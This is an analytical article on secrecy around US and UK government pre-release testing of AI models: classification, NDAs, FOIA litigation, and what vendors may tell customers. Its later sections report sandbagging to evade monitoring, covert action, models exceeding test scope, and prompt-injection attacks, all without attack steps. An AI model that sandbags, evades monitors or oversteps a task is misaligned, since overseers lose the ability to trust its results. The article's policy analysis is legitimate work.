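If the analyst Jessica Ji is right that American developers can't in practice refuse these reviews, they may also find it harder to withdraw from them. That would weaken the claim that the government would lose access to models if it published its findings, although a company that can't refuse a review can still be unhelpful.

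The need for cooperation justifies protecting trade secrets, such as how a classifier works, and hiding the existence of an unreleased model until its launch. It does not justify hiding that the safeguards failed, because disclosing the failure is embarrassing but need not reveal how they work. If the developer alone decides what counts as proprietary, it will be tempted to include embarrassing findings. Evaluators can also reduce the risk of leaks without publishing less. On 1 October, UK AISI described recent improvements to the security of its testing environment and the work that remained.

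### How much secrecy each reason supports

| Reason | Rules | Fact of a review | Methods | Findings | Changes made in response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A report may guide attackers | Publish | Publish | Withhold attack steps | Withhold dangerous details, publish overall results | Withhold details that help people get round the defences |
| A flaw needs time to be fixed | Publish | Publish | Withhold until the fix if they expose the flaw | Withhold until the fix | Publish after the fix |
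| Published tests lose value | Publish, without test questions | Publish | Withhold questions and exact set-ups while in use | Publish scores | Publish |
| Results may reveal intelligence | Withhold classified thresholds | Usually publish | Withhold classified parts, perhaps permanently | Withhold those that rest on classified knowledge | Withhold those that reveal classified knowledge |
| Developers may stop cooperating | Publish | Withhold until the model's launch | Withhold details of the developer's systems | Withhold trade secrets, publish whether safeguards held | Withhold trade secrets |

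Governments can also publish combined results. The UK AI Security Institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report gave aggregated results from two years of tests on more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In a later comparison, the institute disclosed that its internal evaluations in 2025 had put open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. Publishing only figures like these protects individual developers and helps governments plan, but a hospital can't use them to choose a model. Some others get more information, as the UK government says that the institute's findings feed into its work with AI companies, national security partners and other countries.

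The case for secrecy is weakest for the rules of a review. Publishing a developer's rights, the steps of the process and the grounds for a decision would not show anyone how to attack anything, though a threshold or a list of tests may have to stay classified. The White House has nevertheless kept the whole August framework private.

### Objections from Congress and the coalition

The two main American appeals for openness asked for different things. Budd's letter of June 2026, sent after CAISI reportedly stopped publishing, was about research findings. The senator argued that published findings help later researchers and the outside organisations that test models. In the press release that followed on 30 June, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), his office presented publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge.

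Budd's letter praised the NSA's expertise and acknowledged the risk that adversaries might steal American technology. It asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", rather than in full. Budd thereby accepted most of the arguments for withholding details, but left officials to decide how much could be published. The letter's only mention of businesses that build on AI concerned unsafe Chinese models.

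The second appeal came on 9 September from 28 organisations on the left and right, including Americans for Prosperity, the R Street Institute, Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they asked President Trump to publish the framework's rules. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but insisted that it disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

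The signatories' case was partly about accountability. The framework gives the government early access to powerful models, and the signatories thought it also let the government restrict the public's access to them. Congress also needs to know the existing rules to write better ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation had earlier compared AI with banking, where outside auditors need to understand how regulators define a violation. That comparison is a good argument for making the rules public, but it doesn't show that the findings about each company should be public too.

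The coalition also argued that secret rules favour the largest developers. A company that has seen the framework can plan its safeguards, paperwork and launch date around it, while one that hasn't can't easily tell whether its next model will need a review or how long that might take, and may lose customers to a larger rival that can. The signatories also saw a risk of "regulatory capture", because large companies may influence the rules when nobody else is there to object. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Stan (2026) made the same point as the coalition in the title of *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

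It is unclear how much the smaller companies have lost. The framework is voluntary, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, and officials reportedly don't plan to test open-weight models under it for now. Few small companies are likely to have a model near the threshold. The signatories gave no example of a company that had lost a customer or delayed a product. Still, the government could easily avoid the disadvantage by publishing most of the rules, which it could do without revealing any findings.

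Gold's article included no White House reply to the letter. By then, the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued the administration to enforce a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework and the legal authority behind it. So a judge may have to decide which parts the government can lawfully withhold.

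## Which rules keep findings secret, and whom do they bind?

Protect Democracy's lawsuit is about what officials must release. Whether a developer may talk about a review is a separate legal question. A vendor that tells a hospital "the government won't let us discuss it" could mean any of several rules, some of which don't bind companies. Only two are likely to stop a developer from describing a review of its own model: classification, if the government gave the developer's staff secret information, and a contract the developer signed.

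| Rule | Whom it restrains | What it protects | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (Executive Order 13526) | People the government gave access to | Information whose disclosure could damage national security | The government |
| Atomic Energy Act | Anyone who holds the data | Nuclear weapons design and related data | The government |
| Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) | Federal officials and employees | Business secrets in government hands | The company, or a law that authorises release |
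| Freedom-of-information exemptions | Nobody; they let an agency refuse a request | Varies by exemption | Usually the agency, sometimes a court |
| Nondisclosure agreement (NDA) | Whoever signed it | Whatever the contract specifies | The party it protects |
| Research-agreement law (15 U.S.C. 3710a) | Federal laboratories | A partner's secrets and some joint results | The partner, for its own secrets |

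### Classified information

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs most American classified information. An authorised official can classify information only if it is owned or controlled by the government, or was produced by or for it. The information must also fall into one of eight subject areas, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do. The areas include intelligence methods and the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security, so the results of a cyber test could easily qualify. The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide a mistake, spare someone embarrassment or restrain competition.

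To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a reason to know the information and a signed agreement, usually the government's Standard Form 312. Signatories promise not to pass the information to anyone without authorisation, and the promise still applies after they leave the job. Anyone who breaks it can lose their clearance and be prosecuted.

This promise is personal, so it applies even between colleagues. Suppose the NSA briefs two cleared engineers at a developer on how the company's model performed. They can't repeat the result to the colleague who answers customers' security questionnaires, or to a chief executive without a clearance. A salesperson could then mistakenly tell a bank, in good faith, that the company has no such result.

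The software vendor and the hospital have signed no such agreement. They still couldn't safely forward a leaked assessment, because the Espionage Act can apply to people without clearances who pass on national defence information, although prosecutors have seldom used it against such people.

Classification applies to specific information, not to a whole subject. If the NSA has a classified assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI can't publish it. OpenAI could still publish its own "Critical" cyber rating for the model, and anyone can repeat the British institute's results.

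A developer may learn little from a government test of its own model. When the National Nuclear Security Administration tested Claude, before the 2026 order, it shared an edited list of warning signs with Anthropic. Anthropic built a classifier from that list and could publish the classifier's accuracy because the classifier was its own work. The company may never have learned which weapons questions Claude answered correctly, and any cleared staff who did learn couldn't tell a customer. A buyer who asked about nuclear risk would therefore hear about the classifier but very little about the tests.

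### Can a developer's own finding become classified?

The government usually can't classify the results of a company's own tests. If Anthropic's staff test a model on the company's computers with questions they wrote themselves, the government neither produced the result nor controls it, so Executive Order 13526 gives officials no power to classify it. Under the government's operating manual for companies that do classified work, information a company develops outside a classified contract can be classified only if it incorporates classified information the company had already received, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it.

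A developer could lose this freedom if it runs the test for the government under a classified contract, uses a benchmark that the NSA supplied, or reveals in its report something that an employee learned in a classified briefing. If the same engineers attend those briefings and write the system card, the company could struggle to show that a sentence in the card did not come from a briefing. A careful company would separate the people who attend briefings from those who write the card, or ask the agency before publishing.

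Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data about their design is restricted from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. Lawyers call such data "born secret". In 1979 the government used the Act to obtain an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional. A developer whose own testers got a working nuclear weapon design from a model might therefore hold restricted data, even if no official had ever used the model.

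Giving a finding to the government doesn't give it control over the developer's own copy. Officials could classify their analysis of the finding, but they would need another legal ground to stop the company from publishing the original. A court order against publication would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which the Supreme Court applied in 1971 when it let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

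### The developer's own secrets

Evaluators see a lot of proprietary information, such as the design of a developer's classifiers and its internal policies. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal official or employee to disclose, without legal authority, business secrets learned on the job. Offenders lose their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The Act also covers some private-sector staff on loan to an agency, but it places no duty on the company that owns the secrets.

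So Anthropic doesn't break the Trade Secrets Act by publishing how its own classifier works, and a vendor that cites the Act to justify its silence about its own product has misunderstood the law. A CAISI employee might refuse to answer a hospital's questions because of the Act, but the developer's consent would remove most of that obstacle.

The same reasoning determines what a developer can release. It can waive protection for its own secrets, because that protection exists for its benefit, but it can't waive protection for the government's. One finding can contain both kinds of secret. Suppose the NSA uses a developer's model and an attack known only to the agency to break into a test network. The developer could publish how the model works and which safeguards it has since changed, but it would need the NSA's permission to describe the attack.

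A software vendor one step down the supply chain from the developer can waive even less. If it holds the developer's confidential documents under a contract, the developer decides who else may see them.

### What did the developers sign?

An NDA binds only the parties who agree to it, and only on its terms. It might cover just the developer's documents, or it might forbid both sides to mention that a review took place. The hospital can't breach the developer's agreement with CAISI because it isn't a party to it, but trade secret law might apply if the hospital knowingly used information leaked in breach of that agreement.

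Outsiders can't tell which kind of contract CAISI uses. *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (Nextgov/FCW, 2024) reported that NIST declined to release its memoranda with the two companies, citing "commercial sensitivities". CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements. The terms don't appear to have required complete silence, because OpenAI and Anthropic both published posts describing flaws that CAISI had found, and NIST pointed readers to those posts in September 2025. But CAISI may have approved the posts first, and it might not approve disclosure of a flaw that the developer hadn't fixed.

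The law on cooperative research and development agreements, or CRADAs, may also keep findings secret. Under these agreements, a federal laboratory and an outside partner pool staff or equipment for research. The law forbids the laboratory to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information obtained from its partner. It also lets the laboratory keep some of its own results secret for up to five years, if they would have counted as confidential had the partner supplied them. CAISI could therefore have a legal basis for withholding its own test scores under a CRADA.

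The testing agreements appear not to be CRADAs. NIST called the 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding, and a spokesperson told Axios in May 2026 that the renegotiated ones "reflect updated MOUs". NIST described its arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only as "agreements". NIST evidently uses the term "CRADA" when it applies, because the term is in the headline of its *Announcement* of CAISI's work with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for secure computation.

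An agreement's label doesn't quite settle whether it is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), because Congress defined CRADAs by their content. The testing agreements also provide for joint research, and a government lawyer might argue that at least this part counts as a CRADA. Until the agreements are published, a buyer has no good reason to accept the CRADA law as an explanation for secrecy. Even if that law did apply, it would restrain the laboratory, and a developer would be bound only by the promises in its own agreement.

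Companies may also keep quiet when no rule requires it. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes on 12 June to comply with the directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, and lifted the controls on 30 June. A developer that has lost its main products for more than two weeks will probably hesitate to publish a finding that officials would rather keep private. A customer can't tell this caution from a legal duty unless the vendor names the rule it is following.

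### The wording of the 2026 order

Executive Order 14409 mentions nondisclosure once, in section 3(b)(ii). That clause lets developers give the government access to covered frontier models on "appropriate" conditions, which cover nondisclosure, confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, and how officials protect and use the developer's intellectual property. The conditions attach grammatically to the government's access, so they read most naturally as protection for the developer, which is handing over a valuable unreleased model and doesn't want officials to copy or discuss it.

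The clause does not require the developer to keep the findings secret, but it doesn't rule out such a duty, since it leaves open whom the conditions bind. The August framework presumably settles that. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the framework was supposed to spell out these conditions. A developer that joined might therefore have accepted a duty to keep the findings secret that is not in the published order.

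The findings come under section 3(a), which has agencies share their cyber assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Under section 5(c) of the Federal Register text, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer can't sue for its own model's result. The developer might learn only whether its model is covered, and the software company that rents the model may not learn even that.

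The order doesn't make everything connected with a review classified. It describes the benchmarking process as classified but doesn't use that word for the framework. Officials could classify a detailed assessment and still let a developer say that its model went through the process. The framework might show whether they will allow this.

### What the Freedom of Information Act can and can't do

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone the right to request records from a federal agency, and nine exemptions let the agency refuse. FOIA doesn't apply to companies, so nobody can file a request with OpenAI, and an exemption doesn't stop OpenAI from publishing its own copy of a record. The exemptions generally don't require the agency to refuse, either. The Supreme Court held this in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), after the carmaker tried to use FOIA to stop the government from releasing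 reports about its workforce. Any ban on release has to come from another law, such as the Trade Secrets Act.

Exemption 4 matters most for developers. It covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from a person or company. For decades, most courts asked whether release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court ended that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It sided with a grocers' trade group that had fought a South Dakota newspaper's request for Agriculture Department data on how much each store took in food stamps. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

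*Argus Leader* makes it fairly easy to protect what a developer gives CAISI, because the developer needn't prove that publication would help a rival. A 2016 amendment to FOIA separately requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold most records. Still, a buyer can't infer from an Exemption 4 refusal that the documents contain something bad, since they may be ordinary papers that the company keeps private.

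It is less clear that Exemption 4 protects the findings. When CAISI runs its own test and records a score, it has arguably produced the information rather than obtained it from the developer. In 2010 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the Federal Reserve could not use the exemption to withhold details of its emergency loans, because the Fed had generated those details itself. Courts do protect government documents that would reveal information a company supplied. A report on how a classifier works would probably qualify, but a bare statement that the safeguards failed is less likely to.

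### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

The dispute over the August framework has put several of these exemptions before a federal court in Washington. On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms of participation and the legal authority for the scheme. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the order called for.

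Protect Democracy asked for quick treatment but didn't get it. The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Treasury and the export-control bureau had 10 days to decide whether to speed up the request, and neither answered in time. The group sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) set out its argument that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, with no oversight from Congress or the public.

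Protect Democracy's lawsuit does not seek any model's results. The group told the court that it did not want classified information, and it excluded the benchmarks and the threshold for a covered model from its request. Its argument also covered business customers. It pointed out that their clients can't know whether a vendor has privileged access to frontier models.

The first release came quickly, but nearly all of its 132 pages from the science office were redacted, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The readable parts showed that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. On 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of record. The two sides also reached an agreement that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration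 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but on 30 October the administration declined to hand over the key documents.

Its refusal came with a Vaughn index, which describes each record an agency is withholding, gives the reason, and is named after a 1973 case. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index in detail. The four agencies had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and said they could not release any part of them.

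| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (another law requires secrecy), 5 (internal and privileged communications) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters that told AI laboratories which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 |

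The national security claim seems to conflict with earlier official statements. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that although the framework was unclassified, the White House wouldn't necessarily broadcast it. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified records. Perhaps the official was speaking imprecisely, or only part of the document is classified. Officials may also have classified it later. If they did so after a FOIA request, Executive Order 13526 required a senior official to direct the decision document by document. An anonymous remark to reporters probably won't defeat the claim, because courts generally look for a specific, official disclosure. But a judge could reasonably ask when officials classified the framework and who ordered it.

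Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House has already gone through the framework with AI companies. If the text is classified, those companies' representatives should have had clearances. If they didn't, officials either broke their own rules or left out the sensitive parts.

The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3. The Act protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government. It might cover a description of a jailbreak, but it less clearly covers a seven-page set of procedures, unless the procedures contain similar technical material.

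Exemption 5 covers internal government communications. Under it, the government invokes separate privileges for deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president. The deliberative privilege normally ends when officials adopt a document as policy, and the framework appears to be final. The presidential privilege can last longer. In an unrelated case, the U.S. government (2026) argued in May that this privilege covers documents written after a decision as well as before. In 2013, however, a judge in the same Washington court ordered the release of a presidential directive on development policy that officials had circulated well beyond the president's advisers. A court seems at least as likely to order the release of a document that the White House has shown to private companies.

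The government did not claim Exemption 4 for the framework, so it has not told the court that the framework contains developers' business secrets. It claimed that exemption only for the trusted-partner records, arguing that officials drew the partners from confidential customer lists supplied by the developers. A developer could publish its own customer list, although its customers might object, but it may not be free to publish the government's selection from that list, because the government also claims that those records are classified.

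The index includes a draft executive order, which the government offered as the record covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. That is a strange choice, because the draft dates from nine days before Trump signed the final order. Protect Democracy had also asked for GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, but the index lists none.

The court doesn't have to accept any of this. In a different case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained that judges usually review a refusal afresh and the agency has to justify it. Judges tend to defer to officials on national security, but their deference has limits. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, where Protect Democracy sued, once told the CIA to redo inadequate index entries or produce the records, and the agency then released eight of the documents in full. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on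 the AI records by 6 November, and none had come to light by early December.

Even if Protect Democracy won everything it asked for, a hospital would not learn how Claude or GPT performed. But if the seven pages contain the promised nondisclosure terms, their release would show whether a developer that lets the government test its model must also keep the result secret, which the hospital cannot now verify.

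## What may a vendor tell its customers?

A developer can usually tell customers what its own tests found and what it has changed in the product. It needs permission to share a government evaluator's confidential findings, and only the government can release classified ones. The answers below apply to an American developer discussing its own model.

| Information | Usual position | Why | Under the August 2026 framework |
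|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own test results | Normally free | The developer produced and owns them; nuclear weapons data is the main exception | Probably the same |
| The fact and dates of a government review | Normally free, unless the testing agreement forbids it | Developers have announced reviews before, but the agreements are secret | Unknown |
| The scope of the review | Dependent on consent, beyond the general subject | The evaluator may want to protect its methods | Unknown for the general subject, barred for classified details |
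| Unclassified findings under an NDA | Dependent on consent | The party that the NDA protects can allow disclosure | Unknown, because any nondisclosure terms are secret |
| Classified findings | Barred | Only the government can declassify them or clear someone to see them | Barred |
| Fixes made afterwards | Normally free | The repair is the developer's own work | Unknown whether the developer may credit the review |
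| The same finding, reproduced independently | Normally free | A tester who used no protected information has no secret to keep | Probably the same for outsiders, unknown for participants |

The framework leaves much unclear because Executive Order 14409 allows nondisclosure conditions without specifying whom they bind. If they bind only officials, a developer could announce that its model had gone through the process and publish any unclassified results it received. If they also bind developers, it might need permission even to confirm that it took part. NIST's May 2026 description of CAISI's separate testing agreements also doesn't mention what developers may disclose.

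### Fixes and repeated findings

Announcing a fix can reveal the finding behind it. Suppose a developer announces, the day after a classified test, that its model will no longer answer questions about one brand of industrial controller. Readers could guess what the testers had found. The developer can reduce that risk by describing the change in general terms or releasing it along with others. Even if it is free to describe the change, it may need the agency's consent to say that the review prompted it.

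In a policy dated 20 November, OpenAI (2025) promised to assign public identification numbers, called CVE IDs, to security flaws that outsiders report in its systems. It publishes a record of each flaw in the public CVE list, which corporate security teams commonly follow. As worded, the policy would cover a technical flaw that CAISI reported, though a confidentiality agreement might delay publication.

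A private tester can publish what it finds independently, even if the government has classified the same finding. Suppose the NSA has a classified finding that a model can break into a certain kind of network. A security firm that gets the same result from testing the public version can publish it, because the firm never saw the NSA's work. The developer can then discuss the firm's result with customers, but its cleared staff can't confirm that the NSA found the same thing.

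A developer that repeats the test itself has to be more careful, because its cleared staff may have suggested what to look for. Outsiders don't have that problem, but they often lack the access they would need to repeat the test, and without it the freedom to publish a repeated finding is of little use. They also depend on how much the developer's own documents explain. Simula assessed verifiability, transparency and reporting practices when it compared Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four of the company's earlier cards and with others from OpenAI and Google.

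### Why signing an NDA may not help the customer

If a hospital asks about a government review, the vendor might offer to say more once the hospital signs an NDA. An NDA can allow the vendor to share its own secrets, such as unpublished test results, design documents or a private security audit, but it doesn't release the vendor from a promise to a government to keep information secret.

The hospital's NDA is a promise to the vendor, and it can't release the vendor from a promise to someone else. A developer that shows the hospital a confidential CAISI finding without CAISI's permission breaks its agreement with CAISI, however carefully the hospital guards the document. To share the finding, the developer would need CAISI's consent or an agreement that allows disclosure to customers who accept the same duty of confidentiality. Commercial NDAs often allow such disclosure to lawyers and auditors,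 but it is unknown whether CAISI's agreements allow it to customers.

Classified findings are even harder to share, because a customer needs both a security clearance and a government-recognised reason to see the information. A vendor can't grant a clearance, and a commercial NDA doesn't provide either one. A bank's security chief who already holds a clearance for other work would still need such a reason.

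Signing a confidentiality agreement can also leave the customer worse off. A hospital that learns in confidence about a flaw may be unable to warn a neighbouring hospital or tell its insurer, unless the contract allows it. Before signing, it makes sense to ask what kind of information the vendor is offering and who owns it.

### Resellers that know no more than their customers

The company that sells the hospital its discharge-letter program has probably not seen any government findings about the model. It rents the model and reads the same system card as everyone else. It has no agreement with CAISI, and the developer has no obvious reason to send it the results. If the hospital asks about them, the company's full and honest answer may be that it doesn't know. Saying that it isn't allowed to discuss the results would wrongly suggest that it had seen them.

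A reseller can still tell the hospital exactly which model and version the program uses, and when it last changed them. It can also ask the developer in writing whether a government tested that version, and pass on the reply if the developer agrees. The developer may answer a software company with thousands of users even if it would not answer a single rural hospital.

The reseller can also test its own product, for example by hiding an instruction in a fake referral letter and checking whether the program obeys it. It can normally share the result, subject to its contract with the developer. This test would cover the whole program as the hospital uses it, which a government test of the underlying model might not.

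Some resellers know more than their customers because the developer has given them confidential documents, which they need the developer's permission to share. A vendor's size doesn't reliably indicate whether its salespeople have such documents. Even a Google salesperson selling Google's own model may know only what is public if only a few engineers received the government's feedback.

### Government testing in the latest safety reports

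Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish long safety reports about their main models. All three companies' reports describe outside testing, but some make it easier than others to tell whether a government did any of it. The comparison below covers OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and two Anthropic cards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the newer Anthropic card section by section. "Alignment" here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and "monitorability" means how well others can spot misbehaviour from the reasoning the model writes out.

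| Report | Government tester named in headings | Other outside testing in headings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | None | Autonomy, cyber safeguards and resistance to hostile instructions |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026, as listed by Mowshowitz | UK AISI, in the alignment chapter | METR, on capabilities |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | UK AISI, on alignment and monitorability | Apollo Research, on alignment |
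| Google, Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | None in the chapters on misuse | Weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |

The general section on outside testing in Anthropic's 5.1 card mentions only "external evaluators" and leaves their specific contributions to later chapters. UK AISI's absence from the headings fits a press report of the following week. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 ahead of its launch. According to the Financial Times' unnamed sources, the refusal worried both the institute and the British government. Telling customers that a review did not take place would not normally reveal anyone's confidential findings.

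About ten weeks later, the 5.2 card had a section on UK AISI's testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented the new models as upgrades, so a customer might easily assume that the old and new versions had undergone the same outside tests. Anyone asking about government testing therefore needs to name the exact version.

Google has been slow to name testers before. According to a chronology by the campaign group PauseAI, Google did not answer when Fortune magazine asked in April 2025 whether UK AISI had helped test Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's first safety report on that model did not mention outside testing. An update twelve days later referred to "third party external testers" without identifying them. By December, Google DeepMind (2025) was naming private firms that tested its models, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode.

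Developers can evidently disclose how much access a government had, at least in outline. Anthropic wrote that its outside evaluators tested versions of the 5.1 model with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and that their input informed its launch decision. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that, for one developer, CAISI and UK AISI both examined cyber, biological and chemical capabilities as well as safeguards. The longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release was between two and three weeks.

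Dates and unfavourable results can also become public. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI had begun a routine cyber evaluation on 25 July and had contacted the company on 3 August. The institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had sometimes gone beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI did not name the other laboratory in that account.

The American government has also published results about a named American model. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested OpenAI's o1 jointly with its British counterpart. NIST reported that o1 performed about as well as the comparison models in all three areas tested, except that it was more capable in cyber challenges involving cryptography. The two institutes also released a technical report. Pre-release testing therefore does not by itself require the findings to be kept secret.

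A customer who reads only the system card on launch day may miss later results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, two weeks before UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* and 15 days before a private evaluator's findings.

That evaluator, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published details of a kind that customers rarely get about an American government review. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. It tested several versions of the model, including one with no biological safeguards. With the separate safety classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every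 such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused them throughout.

A buyer can learn from this account what the weakness was, which version had it, and whether the complete product would have stopped the requests anyway. SecureBio disclosed all this without publishing instructions for an attack. CAISI could describe an unclassified finding the same way if its agreements allowed it.

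### The ChatGPT Agent flaws, from discovery to disclosure

Government findings sometimes reach customers, as CAISI's findings on ChatGPT Agent did in 2025. OpenAI published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on 17 July. CAISI attacked the released version, so customers could already have been using the product when the testers found two flaws in it.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. CAISI told OpenAI as soon as it had a working attack, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

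OpenAI announced the flaws publicly on 12 September. It said the joint work took place in July, so the announcement probably came about six weeks or more after the repair. Its post disclosed the number of flaws, the general method of attack, the success rate, the possible harm and the speed of the repair, and it credited CAISI.

OpenAI did not give the day of the report or the repair, identify the faulty components or publish the steps of the attack. It also did not say whether anyone had exploited the flaws before the repair. Leaving out the attack steps was reasonable, because other companies' agents might have similar weaknesses. The dates and any evidence of earlier attacks would have been safer to publish and more useful. They could have helped a bank that had used the product in July decide whether to check its accounts for intruders.

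The government published its own, much shorter account on 25 September. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) gave no technical details. It credited security improvements to CAISI's research and evaluations, done with UK AISI, and referred readers to the companies' posts. OpenAI is therefore the only public source for the success rate and the one-day repair, although NIST probably would not have referred readers to a post that CAISI considered wrong.

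Suppose a bank had asked its software vendor in August 2025 whether CAISI had found anything. The vendor probably wouldn't have known. OpenAI did know, but might have needed CAISI's consent to answer. Once OpenAI published its post on 12 September, the vendor could have forwarded it without an NDA or anyone's permission. A finding reaches customers several links down the supply chain most easily when the developer publishes it.

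The same post covered UK AISI's work on biological safeguards, which ran from May through the release of GPT-5 in August, with roughly weekly meetings. The institute found configuration flaws that let malicious content enter or leave the system without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the product to fix them. OpenAI also reported the institute's judgement that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end of the work, anyone developing an attack that beat the full system would have set off many warnings and probably been banned. A developer can sometimes share an evaluator's conclusion, then, as well as the fixes it made in response. The institute may have agreed to this more readily because the conclusion was favourable.

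### Findings from the developers' own tests

Developers can disclose much more when the findings are their own. In October 2026, Google published a long report on Gemini 4 Argon that assessed whether the model cheats, exploits loopholes in its tasks or oversteps its instructions. Google also considered whether the model can tell that it is being tested for knowledge of weapons, and whether it deliberately does badly on such tests. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to the model's safety and security the same month.

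The report also covers whether AI is speeding up AI development. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some components of the work, with humans still involved. Governments have an interest in this question, but a developer normally doesn't need any government's permission to publish its own findings.

Anthropic was able to publish its own conclusions about sensitive subjects that governments also test, including some that are uncomfortable for the company. In the 5.1 card, it acknowledged that it could not be fully confident whether its model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It applies the stricter safeguards as if the model would. It also found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat better than earlier models at acting covertly.

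OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught. On 22 September, OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of how models handle health questions, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. A hospital that had saved the first version of the model's card would have had the wrong figures.

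Some of these results are directly relevant to a hospital that uses a model. In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide hostile instructions in outside material, up from 96.23% in the earlier comparison. This means about one attack in 480 succeeded, compared with one in 27 before. The vendor of the discharge-letter program can quote those figures freely, but an attacker who can send the hospital hundreds of letters might still succeed with one of them.

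## When does silence, or a claim of government testing, mislead?

Suppose CAISI finds that a hidden instruction can take control of a model, and its agreement with the developer forbids the developer to say so. A hospital asks the developer's salesperson, who knows about the finding, how the test went. Declining to answer would be silence. "CAISI spent three weeks on it, and we're very proud of this model" would be a half-truth, because both parts may be accurate but the hospital will probably conclude that the test went well. "CAISI found nothing" would be a false statement.

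A seller can normally correct a half-truth by adding the missing fact, but this salesperson would break the agreement by doing so. The honest choice is therefore to decline to answer.

### When American law requires a seller to speak

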